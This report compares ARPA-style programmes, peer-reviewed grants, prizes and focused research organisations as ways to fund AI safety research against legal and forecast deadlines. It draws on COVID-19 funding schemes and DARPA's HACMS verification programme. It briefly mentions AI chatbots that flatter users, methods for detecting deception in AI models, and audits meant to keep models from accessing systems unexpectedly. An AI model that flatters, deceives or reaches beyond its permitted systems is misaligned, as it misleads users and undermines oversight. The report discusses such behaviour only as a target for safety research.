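# Funding AI safety research against a deadline: ARPA-style programmes, peer-reviewed grants, prizes and focused research organisations

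## The four funding structures and what a deadline asks of them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments, charities and AI companies fund it, and they must decide who chooses the problem, who does the work and when to pay. The US federal government alone uses more than a dozen kinds of arrangement to spend roughly $150 billion a year on research and development, according to *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026). Four structures are relevant to a funder who wants safety results by a certain date: ARPA-style programmes, peer-reviewed grants, prize competitions and focused research organisations (FROs).

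The research comes in two broad kinds. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, such as finding a training method that stops a chatbot from flattering people when it should correct them. Assurance research is work on producing evidence, such as tests, audits or proofs, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One example is building tools to prove mathematically that a piece of control software can never send a forbidden command. The two kinds overlap because researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it worked.

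### Who decides, who pays and who can stop the work

Economists divide research funding into push and pull, according to what triggers the payment. In push funding, as the Center for Global Development's *Case for more pull financing* explains, the funder bets on particular teams and gives them money to pursue a goal. In pull funding, the funder promises a reward for solutions that meet criteria announced beforehand. Prizes are pull funding, and the other three structures are push funding.

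| | ARPA-style programme | Grant peer review | Prize competition | Focused research organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The programme manager, with the agency's approval | Researchers, within an area the funder names | The funder, who also writes the test or the judging rules | The founders, in agreement with their funders |
| Who picks the teams? | The programme manager | The funder, guided by expert reviewers' scores | Nobody in advance: teams enter themselves | Funders back one founding team, which hires the rest |
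| When does money move? | During the work, subject to milestones | Before or during the work | After a team succeeds or wins | Before and during the work |
| Who bears the cost of failure? | The funder | The funder | The competitors | The funders |
| Who can stop the work early? | The programme manager | Mostly the researchers themselves | Each team, for itself | The board and funders, at agreed decision points |

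ARPA-style programmes are named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The model depends on the authority of one person, the programme manager, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018). Managers come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government and serve for three to five years. At ARPA-E, the energy department's version of the agency, a manager talks to researchers, drafts a programme (say $30 million for ten teams), and pitches it to the agency's leadership. The manager then chooses the teams and may overrule outside reviewers. Teams report every quarter, and the manager can change their budgets and milestones or cancel their projects.

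Grant peer review spreads that authority out. Researchers propose projects, a panel of experts scores them, and the funder typically combines the scores into a ranking. Once funded, researchers usually run their own projects. This protects a good idea from one manager's bad judgement, but it leaves the funder with little say if the field moves on halfway through a three-year grant, which is a worry in AI.

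A prize is paid after the work is done. Challenge Works (2026), which runs such competitions, defines a challenge prize as a reward for whoever first or most effectively solves a problem, and notes that the funder pays only for success. Clancy and colleagues distinguish absolute prizes from relative ones. An absolute prize goes to whoever meets a technical target, like the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach 100 km twice in two weeks. A relative prize goes to whoever does best, like the $2 million DARPA offered for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course.

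For a funder with a deadline, it matters whether a prize has a fixed date or a fixed goal. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the trade-off. With a fixed date, the organisers can describe the goal loosely, but they may not receive a satisfactory entry in time. With a fixed goal, they must define success very clearly, and the contest can run for a long time. The second design is particularly difficult for safety research. Clancy and colleagues use AI as their example of a field where a policymaker may know that a risk exists but be unable to say what a verifiably safe system would look like. They also note that competitors must finance themselves until the payout, so a long contest favours teams whose backers can wait for a return.

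Focused research organisations (FROs) are the newest of the four structures. An FRO is a non-profit with a full-time team and a fixed life that builds one tool, dataset or method as a public good. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch such organisations. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) gives their typical size as 10 to 30 employees and $20–50 million over three to seven years. Convergent's first FROs followed DARPA in setting numerical milestones years ahead. That worked poorly, so the teams now revise their near-term goals several times a year, while keeping go/no-go points at which they may abandon the project. An ARPA-style manager with ten performers can drop two and continue with the rest, but a funder whose FRO fails loses the whole investment.

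### Where the deadlines come from

Some deadlines are written into law. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, which similar laws in California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The legislative text before signing, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a large developer as one that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

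The same text requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It does not list the best practices, so assurance research has to develop them. The audit covers compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, which is narrower than whether a model is safe. A developer could follow its published procedure exactly while the tests in that procedure miss a dangerous capability. Companies can therefore meet the legal deadline without the research, but the audits will be less useful.

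The White House Accord has nearer deadlines but is less binding. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text gave no dates, but at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House said the controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways"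 (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

Four weeks is too short to commission any research, so the first auditors will have to use existing methods. New research can help only with later rounds.

Other deadlines depend on forecasts of when much more capable AI will arrive, and informed people disagree by decades. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October, 91% of the company's responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert on its panel put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does,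 the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

The two surveys asked about different milestones, so their numbers don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic asked about a single kind of achievement. The panel's AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system might make a great discovery in chemistry years before it could meet that standard. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because 91% is a share of people who hold an expectation and 2050 is the middle of a set of dates.

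Neither group is an obvious authority. Anthropic's staff see the technology up close, but they work for a company whose prospects depend on it. The panel, polled between 20 April and 11 May 2026, has already underestimated the pace of progress on at least one short-range question. It was asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public all fell between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR put an Anthropic model at three hours and six minutes. One benchmark is weak evidence about 2050, but a funder would be unwise to plan on the panel's median alone.

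### Where the time goes

Whether a structure can meet any of these dates depends on its time to use, the time from the decision to fund until someone outside the project relies on the result. It has five parts:

- **Design of the call:** deciding what to ask for and how to judge it.
- **Selection:** inviting proposals and choosing among them.
- **Start-up:** signing contracts, hiring people and getting access to computers and models.
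- **Research:** the work itself.
- **Adoption:** turning a result into something that a developer, auditor or regulator uses.

Funders more often advertise a shorter measure, time to award, which runs from the opening of a call to the first payment. It covers only selection and the contracting part of start-up.

Suppose two projects get the go-ahead on 1 December 2026. One develops a new method for detecting deception in AI models. The other adapts existing tests so that auditors can use them. The figures below are in months and are invented.

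| | New detection method | Adapted audit test |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 2 |
| Selection | 6 | 6 |
| Start-up | 3 | 1 |
| Research | 36 | 6 |
| Adoption | 12 | 3 |
| **Time to use** | **69** | **18** |
| Time to use if selection takes 1 month | 64 | 13 |

Cutting selection from six months to one hardly matters for the detection method, though it is a large administrative achievement. It moves the finish from September 2032 to April 2032, which saves about 7% of the 69-month total. Even instant selection would save only six months, while shortening the research by a quarter would save nine. For the audit test, the same five months are 28% of the total, and saving them moves the finish from June 2028 to 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins.

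The fixed stages of an ARPA-style programme can take longer than a funder in a hurry might expect. Azoulay and colleagues report that designing an ARPA-E programme can take up to 18 months and that its projects typically last three years. Together, these stages can take as much as 54 months, not counting selection or adoption. A programme on that schedule that began in December 2026 would end its research in June 2031. The results would be too late if the milestone that worries the funder comes in 2030, but there would be time for several programmes in a row before a milestone in 2050. DARPA managers can move millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight, but that speed shortens only selection and start-up, which are small parts of such a schedule.

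The other three structures take time at different stages. Peer-reviewed grants can have a brief design stage because researchers supply the ideas, but reviewers then need months to read the proposals. Prize organisers don't have to select teams at the start, but they must build a test that competitors cannot game and then judge the entries. A focused research organisation (FRO) has to hire its whole staff before it can work at full speed.

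Adoption is the easiest part for funders to forget. Marblestone and colleagues learned that a new tool needs active users as well as a proof of concept, and that building this user base takes a kind of product development. They urge each FRO to plan its hand-over from the beginning. Where that works, adoption overlaps with research, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the five parts. But a funder who saves three months on design by asking for the wrong thing may lose far more time at the end, when nobody wants the result.

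### Why past records are hard to compare

It is hard to choose among the structures by their track records, because success in research is very uneven. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a single triumph can justify many failures, and that the few years before a legislature decides on an agency's future are too short to measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas occur. People associate DARPA with the internet and GPS, and far fewer could name its failed programmes. Much of the testimony also comes from interested parties. Marblestone and Gamick run an organisation that launches FROs, and Challenge Works runs prizes, so they know their structures well but also have reasons to favour them.

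The funding structures are also used for different problems. In 2007 the US Congress ordered fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of biofuel. According to Clancy and colleagues, the policy met its targets through 2022 for corn ethanol, which was a mature technology, but fell far short for ethanol made from the fibrous parts of plants, which still needed scientific advances. Judging the mandate by corn ethanol alone would have overstated its value as a way to pay for innovation. Similarly, a prize for finding software flaws and a grant for the theory of deceptive AI would have different success rates even if prizes and grants were equally good.

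Another difficulty is that we rarely see what the alternative to a funding decision would have produced. In the mid-2000s NASA gave Kistler Aerospace a contract to resupply the International Space Station, then withdrew it amid legal and procurement challenges. It instead held an open competition that paid fixed sums for completed milestones, and SpaceX was among the successful companies. Clancy and colleagues take this as evidence that a programme's design can matter as much as its budget. They may well be right, but nobody knows what Kistler would have built. ARPA-E offers a rare partial view of the alternative because it kept its reviewers' scores. About half of the projects it chose from 2009 to 2015 would have missed out if it had selected projects by score. But ARPA-E never funded the projects that would have taken their places.

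Dates are easier to compare than achievements. Three dates mean the same thing under all four structures: the day a call opened, the day the first payment went out and the day an outside user first relied on a result. Even failed projects have the first two.

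## COVID-19: several funding structures facing one emergency

In early 2020, research funders in many countries began funding work on COVID-19 within weeks of each other. They were all in a hurry but chose projects in different ways, so the pandemic is the nearest thing to a side-by-side test of funding structures. The comparison is rough because some schemes paid for laboratory studies and others for production lines, and several combined features of more than one structure.

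### Fast Grants

Fast Grants began with a five-minute phone call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to Fortune (2023). Scientists were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to COVID-19, and Collison and Cowen worried that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, was moving too slowly. About ten days after the call, they opened a privately financed fund at George Mason University.

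According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, scientists could ask for $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers had 48 hours to decide. The work had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months. Recipients could spend the money as they liked but had to post their papers publicly without waiting for a journal.

Only heads of research projects who were already working on COVID-19 could apply, so the founders expected a few hundred applications at most. RealKM (2021) reports that they received 4,000 serious applications within a week and began paying out millions of dollars within days. Over 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, or roughly $190,000 each. By September 2021, more than 356 papers had credited the fund. The best-known product is SalivaDirect, a saliva test from Yale University, whose School of Public Health had not provided funding in time.

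When the founders later surveyed recipients, 32% said the money had sped up their work by "a few months" and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it, Cowen reports in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). If the 64% are right, Fast Grants did more to fund extra research than to speed research up. But recipients are poor judges of what another funder would have given them a month later, and gratitude may have biased their answers. The survey also left out the thousands of applicants who were turned down, some of whom may have done the same work with other money.

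### Emergency peer review in the UK

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the country's public research councils, tried to speed up peer review. In February 2020 it and the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which funds research for the health service, opened a Rapid Response call for research to develop vaccines and treatments and to understand the disease better. On 31 March UKRI added the much broader Agile Call, which also covered the pandemic's social, economic and environmental effects.

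UKRI first promised decisions within two weeks, then within six. *Process review of UKRI's research and innovation response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) surveyed successful applicants and found that UKRI missed the six-week target more than half the time. More than a third of them waited over ten weeks. UKRI normally takes about four months, so many applicants still heard much sooner than usual, but about a quarter waited roughly as long as they would have in an ordinary year.

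One cause was the number of applications. The main calls drew 6,363, over a third of what UKRI handles in a normal year, and staff had to process many of them within two or three months. About 10% succeeded, compared with the usual 27%. Staff usually approach four or five experts to get three reviews, but they sometimes had to approach 20 or 30, partly because so many of the experts were applicants themselves. UKRI's software couldn't handle a new call at short notice, so staff ran the competition through emails and spreadsheets. Many staff described themselves as burnt out.

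UKRI also kept nearly all the usual steps. Kolarz and colleagues found that it had sped up its procedures without simplifying them much. Technopolis, the consultancy that carried out the review, points out that some foreign funders skipped external review for small or very urgent awards, and that the US National Science Foundation and its Japanese counterpart already had emergency schemes from earlier disasters. UKRI launched a comparable scheme, for projects of three to six months, only in January 2021.

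UKRI had committed its initial £50 million by the summer of 2020 and needed the Treasury's permission to move more of its own budget to COVID-19. It finished its request for £177 million on 23 July, and the Treasury approved £120 million on 28 September. Reviewers had meanwhile found well over 100 further projects worth funding, and those teams had to wait.

UKRI was quickest with researchers it already funded. It let them change the aims of their projects within days or weeks, redirecting £147 million of research. American scientists were waiting for this kind of permission when Collison and Cowen had their phone call.

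Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Impact evaluation of UKRI’s R&I funding response to COVID-19*, report that about 90% of awards produced something meant to help with the response, according to the researchers who received them. Among researchers who had planned a product, process or other solution, almost 40% had one within six months of starting. Government advisers used UKRI-funded studies when deciding how quickly to lift lockdowns, and research on public transport contributed to new ventilation in 1,200 London buses.

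The faster reviewing does not seem to have lasted. In July 2026 UKRI pledged to halve its processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for projects that researchers propose themselves (Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026)). That implies a current wait of about six months.

### RADx and its funnel

NIH normally uses two rounds of review for grants to turn research into products. Outside scientists score the written application, and then an advisory board considers the scores alongside the agency's priorities and budget. Applicants have little contact with the agency in between, and the process takes four to six months.

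On 24 April 2020 Congress gave NIH $1.5 billion to increase the supply of COVID-19 tests within five or six months, although a new test of this type normally takes more than five years to reach the market. NIH launched its Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics programme, RADx, five days later, according to NIH's *RADx Initiative* (2022). RADx Tech, the branch for new technologies, offered up to $500 million in its first call, according to NIH's *RADx Tech White Paper* (2024).

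*RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels* (Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues, 2021) describes how RADx Tech chose its projects. The counts below run to early 2021.

1. **Application.** Companies and inventors filled in a short form, which took them 53 hours on average. An ordinary NIH small-business application can take 100 to 200. RADx Tech accepted applications continuously and reviewed 703.
2. **Viability Panel.** Eight people with backgrounds in business, medicine and NIH management all read every application, usually within a day or two. NIH acted on their advice an average of nine days after submission and sent 138 projects forward.
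3. **Deep dive.** A team led by an experienced executive spent about two weeks with each applicant, looking for weaknesses in the technology and the business plan and helping to fix them.
4. **Steering Panel.** The same eight people and eleven others heard the deep-dive team's findings without the applicant in the room. NIH made its final decision an average of 35 days after submission and funded 60 projects.
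5. **Work Package 1.** Companies received money to check that the test worked and to remove the main technical risks.
6. **Work Package 2.** Companies received much more money for clinical studies, regulatory approval and manufacturing. Advanced projects could skip straight to this stage.

About one application in twelve therefore won funding. The programme made another call in 2021 and had received 824 complete applications by its second anniversary. By then, NIH had funded 47 projects in the first stage and given second-stage contracts to 50 companies. Companies with RADx support had obtained 44 emergency authorisations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

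RADx was closer to an ARPA-style programme. It paid companies in stages, and its staff could propose changing or stopping a project. The main difference is that panels and NIH officials shared the decisions that an ARPA-style manager would make alone. NIH paid companies before they had succeeded, so RADx wasn't a prize competition, although journalists compared it to the television show *Shark Tank*. The first seven companies to reach the manufacturing stage shared $248.7 million, as Fierce Biotech's *NIH picks 7 COVID-19 diagnostic tests in 'Shark Tank' competition* reports.

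Companies supported by NIH added more than 16 million tests to US capacity in September 2020, five months after the programme's launch, and about 2 billion tests and related products within two years. Members of the public used the tests, and many got them free from the government. These are NIH's figures for its own programme, and they don't show how many tests the same companies would have made without it. Tessier and colleagues, whose institution ran the reviews, calculate that the review procedure avoided a total of 13 to 24 years of delay across 60 projects, or about two and a half to five months per project.

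### RECOVERY

The UK's RECOVERY trial was one of the first projects to get money from the Rapid Response call, starting with £2.1 million. Hospitals randomly assigned COVID-19 patients to usual care alone or with one of several existing drugs. The first patients joined in March 2020, and by June the researchers had announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the seriously ill. Doctors could act on this almost at once because hospitals already stocked the drug.

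The National Health Service estimated that dexamethasone had saved about 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021. Kolarz and colleagues divide the RECOVERY grant by the larger number and get about £2 per life, though they note that this leaves out earlier investment. The million also depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the drug, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, RECOVERY would have cost about £20 per life, which is still very cheap.

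It is weak evidence for open competition, though. For the large early studies, UKRI had a clear brief and worked out the details with the research teams, mostly deciding how to support a study rather than whether to. It could do this because the need was obvious and it knew which groups could meet it. UKRI had neither advantage in the later and much larger Agile Call.

### RECOVER: the slow case

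RECOVER, not to be confused with the UK's RECOVERY trial, is NIH's programme on long COVID, the symptoms that can persist for months or years after an infection. Congress appropriated $1.15 billion for it in December 2020, according to KFF Health News' *Long-Covid Patients Are Frustrated That Federal Research Hasn’t Found New Treatments*. Lawmakers wanted NIH to test treatments as well as study the disease. MuckRock reported in *The NIH has poured $1 billion into long Covid research* that by April 2023 NIH had not enrolled a single patient in a treatment trial. Officials had first told Congress to expect trials by autumn 2022, then moved the date three times.

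A trial of the antiviral drug Paxlovid enrolled its first patient in July 2023, 31 months after the appropriation, and followed 959 patients at 69 sites. On 31 August 2026, RECOVER (2026) announced that the drug had worked no better than a placebo. The negative result is useful to doctors and patients, but it came five years and eight months after the appropriation.

Much of the delay came from the order of the work. MuckRock's *'They bungled it'*, drawing on documents obtained with partner newsrooms, found that NIH's contracts provided for treatment trials only once observational research was well under way. Only about 15% of the money, $171.5 million, went to trials, according to MuckRock's *'Underwhelming'*. The observational study then fell behind too. It should have recruited 85% of its participants by spring 2022 but had not done so a year later, partly because the researchers struggled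 to find people who had escaped infection early in the pandemic.

Nobody had clear authority to change the plan. No single NIH official led RECOVER, and NIH handed much of the management to five outside institutions. An adviser who asked for an organisation chart at nearly every meeting still didn't have one after two years. Critics also blame NIH's choice of scientists. It picked teams with strong records in large health datasets, but none of their applications mentioned experience with chronic illnesses caused by other infections.

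NIH replied that it needed to understand the biology before it could choose treatments, and that large trials with shared methods would give definitive answers. This argument has some merit, since RECOVERY's researchers could count deaths within weeks, whereas the Paxlovid trial had to ask people to rate their own fatigue and brain fog for six months. But RECOVERY started testing drugs when doctors knew very little about COVID-19, and by 2021 many other groups were already documenting the symptoms of long COVID.

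A trial at Stanford University helps to separate the causes of RECOVER's delay. It also tested Paxlovid for long COVID, and its researchers announced it in October 2022, the same month as RECOVER's trial. It was recruiting by April 2023, at least three months before RECOVER. The lead researcher said it started sooner because it was smaller, with one drug and one site, and because Pfizer, which makes the drug, funded it directly. So the complexity of RECOVER's trial explains a few months of the delay, but another 22 months had passed before NIH announced the trial.

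NIH added $515 million in 2024 and announced three more trials in September 2025. *NIH officials discuss agency's Long COVID clinical trials, respond to critiques* (Ladyzhets, 2026) reports that none of the three had enrolled a patient by early November 2026. Joseph Breen, one of the officials in charge, said the trial of low-dose naltrexone included young children, so the team had to develop a dissolvible version with the same quality and stability as the adult drug. That is a good reason for a delay, and the team would have had to do this work under any selection process.

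### A wartime precedent

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat think the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is sometimes a better model for a crash research programme than the Manhattan Project, which people often ask to repeat. OSRD began the atomic research and dozens of other programmes. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the engineer Vannevar Bush took a proposal to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940. Roosevelt formally created a research committee 15 days later, and it signed more than 200 contracts in its first year. In June 1941 he made it part of the new OSRD, which had a wider remit that included medicine and engineering development. By mid-1946 OSRD had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. Its researchers made major advances in radar and developed a fuse that set off shells near their targets,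 and OSRD helped bring penicillin into mass production.

Officials at the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in the Second World War worked with the armed forces to choose problems, paid universities and companies to work on them, and sent staff into the field to help troops use the results. Gross and Sampat argue that the US response to COVID-19 concentrated too narrowly on vaccines and might have gained from one organisation with a similarly broad portfolio. They caution that OSRD started with almost no existing system of federal research funding, while today's expertise is spread across many agencies. They also note that much of the history comes from people who ran OSRD and had their own views on post-war science policy, and that Vannevar Bush, its director, stressed that its work had depended on existing basic knowledge.

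### How much of the speed came from structure

Bush's point applies to the pandemic too. Slow, conventional grants had paid for much of what the fast schemes used. Kolarz and colleagues examined UKRI awards in five areas and found that almost all had built on earlier UKRI funding. The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine accounted for more than a quarter of the first 10 billion doses given worldwide. UKRI had supported the research behind it for years but played a smaller part in developing it during the pandemic. RADx Tech took its review method from a group with more than 20 years' experience of turning medical research into products, and Fast Grants accepted only people who had already started work.

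Other conditions were just as unusual. Legislatures supplied large sums quickly. The FDA could authorise tests under emergency rules, and manufacturers knew that governments would buy them. Reviewers worked weekends and holidays, and some members of the Viability Panel worked over 40 hours a week for weeks. An AI safety funder could adopt the 48-hour decision immediately, but it couldn't count on these conditions. Its nearest equivalent to a guaranteed buyer is a legal duty such as the Illinois audit requirement, which covers only some kinds of assurance research.

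These conditions make it impossible to credit the number of tests or lives saved to a funding structure. They matter less for comparisons between schemes that faced the same emergency.

| | Opened | Average award | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response (UKRI and NIHR) | February 2020 | About £900,000 | No surveyed winner waited more than 10 weeks |
| Agile Call (UKRI) | 31 March 2020 | About £335,000 | Often more than 10 weeks |
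| Fast Grants | April 2020 | About $190,000 | 48 hours promised |
| RADx Tech | 29 April 2020 | About $36 million for the first seven manufacturing awards | 35 days on average |

A funder's procedures affect its time to award, even in an emergency. Every scheme was urgent, so urgency can't explain the differences in the last column, and neither can the number of applications, since Fast Grants received about as many in a week as the Agile Call did in nine months. Fast Grants already had its money and asked much less of its reviewers. RADx Tech made far larger investments than UKRI and scrutinised its applicants more closely, yet it usually decided sooner, using standing panels instead of searching for new reviewers each time. Part of UKRI's delay, however, came from a two-month wait for the Treasury rather than from peer review.

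There is much less evidence on whether the fast schemes chose well. Nobody gave the same applications to Fast Grants and to a UKRI panel and compared the results.

RECOVER is the strongest evidence that a programme's structure matters beyond how it selects projects. It was slow despite having emergency money, a mandate from Congress and millions of patients waiting. The difficulty of long COVID, a harder problem than finding a drug that prevents deaths in hospital, doesn't explain why RECOVER put trials behind a large observational study, or why nobody could reverse that decision when the study ran late. RADx's quick selection saved a few months per project, while RECOVER took nearly two years to announce its first treatment trial. A safety funder with a fixed deadline should therefore start testing the methods it already has while basic research continues, and give someone the authority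 to change the order of work.

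## Two formal verification programmes: DARPA's HACMS and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

An ARPA-style programme has a manager who can change the plan alone, an authority that RECOVER lacked. DARPA and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) have each run such a programme on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) largely kept to its plan from 2012 to 2017 and ended with a helicopter that professional hackers couldn't take over. ARIA started Safeguarded AI in 2024 and cancelled a central part of it about a year and a half later.

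### What a proof about software can show

Programmers usually check software by testing it, but a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. In formal verification, researchers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do. A drone's specification might require the software to ignore any command that doesn't carry the operator's credentials. The researchers construct a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a separate program checks each step. If the checker works, researchers can trust a proof that passes, even if a careless person or an unreliable AI system wrote it.

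The proof applies only if its assumptions are true. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, give the example of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a processor). In 2011 researchers tested a range of compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. The researchers found no bugs in the verified core in about six years of processor time.

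Proofs also take a lot of skilled labour. The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. It has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers estimate that they spent two person-years designing and writing the code, eleven proving it correct and another nine improving their tools. One study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts in 2006.

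### HACMS: the plan

DARPA thought a larger programme had some chance of success because seL4 and CompCert already existed. The programme manager, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, briefed potential bidders on 21 February 2012. DARPA posted the call two days later, with a response date of 10 July, according to the notice for DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). Work started in August. In AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, Fisher put the budget at $50 million to $80 million over four and a half years and said more than 100 people were involved.

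DARPA's briefing slides, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), set out three 18-month phases. DARPA wanted vehicle makers, toolmakers for operating systems, toolmakers for control systems, and specialists to fit the pieces together. It would group them into non-competing teams and didn't expect to drop anyone along the way. This approach was gentler than that of the usual ARPA-style manager, who is pictured as cutting the weakest performers. The pressure came instead from a red team of professional hackers, who would attack the vehicles at the start and again at the end of every phase.

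Each team worked on two vehicles: an open one on which all the researchers could try out ideas quickly, and a restricted military one that only its own engineers could modify. The air team had a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots, while the ground team had a robot and a military truck. The air team's project cost $18 million, according to *SMACCM*, an account by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that developed seL4. The air team's other members were Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota.

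### What the red team could do, and what it found

The hackers came from two outside firms, Draper and AIS (Aviation Today, 2016). They had the source code and all the design documents, and sat in on design meetings (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). They could not touch the vehicles or attack the hardware. DARPA focused on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

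| | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | Six weeks, with all code and documents | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| End of phase 1 | The same, against the rebuilt quadcopter | No break-in |
| End of phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the camera software on board | Destroyed the camera software but couldn't reach anything else |
| End of phase 3 | Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

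In the first test, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). The red team soon got into the helicopter's computer system and moved from there to the flight controls.

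During the first phase, the air team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. Galois designed a new programming language that rules out many common mistakes in handling memory, which hackers often exploit. The team then proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or doesn't carry the right credentials.
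- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller.

Even with the third property proved, an enemy could jam the radio so that no message arrives.

The second phase was a harder test because it included software that nobody had verified. Few manufacturers can afford to rewrite all their software, so the air team used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two isolated compartments. One held the verified code that controlled the mission and handled communications. The other ran ordinary Linux with the camera software. The researchers gave the red team administrator access to the Linux compartment and let it run any code there. After six weeks, the attackers had not broken out of it. In one test they launched a full attack during a flight, and the quadcopter lost its camera software but kept flying normally.

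Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way, and it flew 18 months earlier than planned. DARPA later repeated the attack with two test pilots on board. The red team failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

This is better evidence than most security tests provide, since the attackers knew the design and had already got inside. But the test covered only the kinds of attack that DARPA allowed, and a hostile government might work for much longer than six weeks. DARPA reports that nobody has broken into the system since, even in a "hack the drone" contest at the DEF CON hackers' conference.

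### How far the methods spread

Fisher and colleagues, who between them managed HACMS from start to finish, hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs of correctness. Suppliers would then have to learn the methods and could use them for civilian products such as insulin pumps. In the last phase, researchers worked with other military projects, including ground robots, satellites and ship control systems. Each collaboration produced a report on which HACMS tools might help, and some also produced a partial demonstration.

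HACMS didn't lead to the requirement for proofs. Congress included HACMS in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act, but the clause Fisher cites only told the Defense Department to study the methods. In 2025 DARPA acknowledged that the methods' complexity had "until recently" kept defence contractors from adopting them widely. It listed a steep learning curve, a shortage of trained users and tools less polished than ordinary ones among the remaining drawbacks. Midway through HACMS, Fisher had told AFCEA that only researchers with PhDs could do the work.

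DARPA has used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and reports that many of the tools have moved to the armed services for further development and operational use. It has also funded several follow-on programmes. In one of them, PROVERS, Collins Aerospace (2025) combined seL4 with its software for coordinating several drones and ran a surveillance mission in simulation. Its predecessor, Rockwell Collins, was on the HACMS air team in 2012 and helped to invent the approach. Thirteen years later, Collins was still completing what it called an "initial integration" with one of its own products.

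HACMS had a convincing result within about two years of its call, but its methods took far longer to come into use. According to Trustworthy Systems, in December 2023 DARPA named it the agency's most influential programme from ten years earlier. A ten-year wait may be reasonable for military aircraft, which stay in service for decades, but it would be too long for a funder who needs auditors to use a method by 2028.

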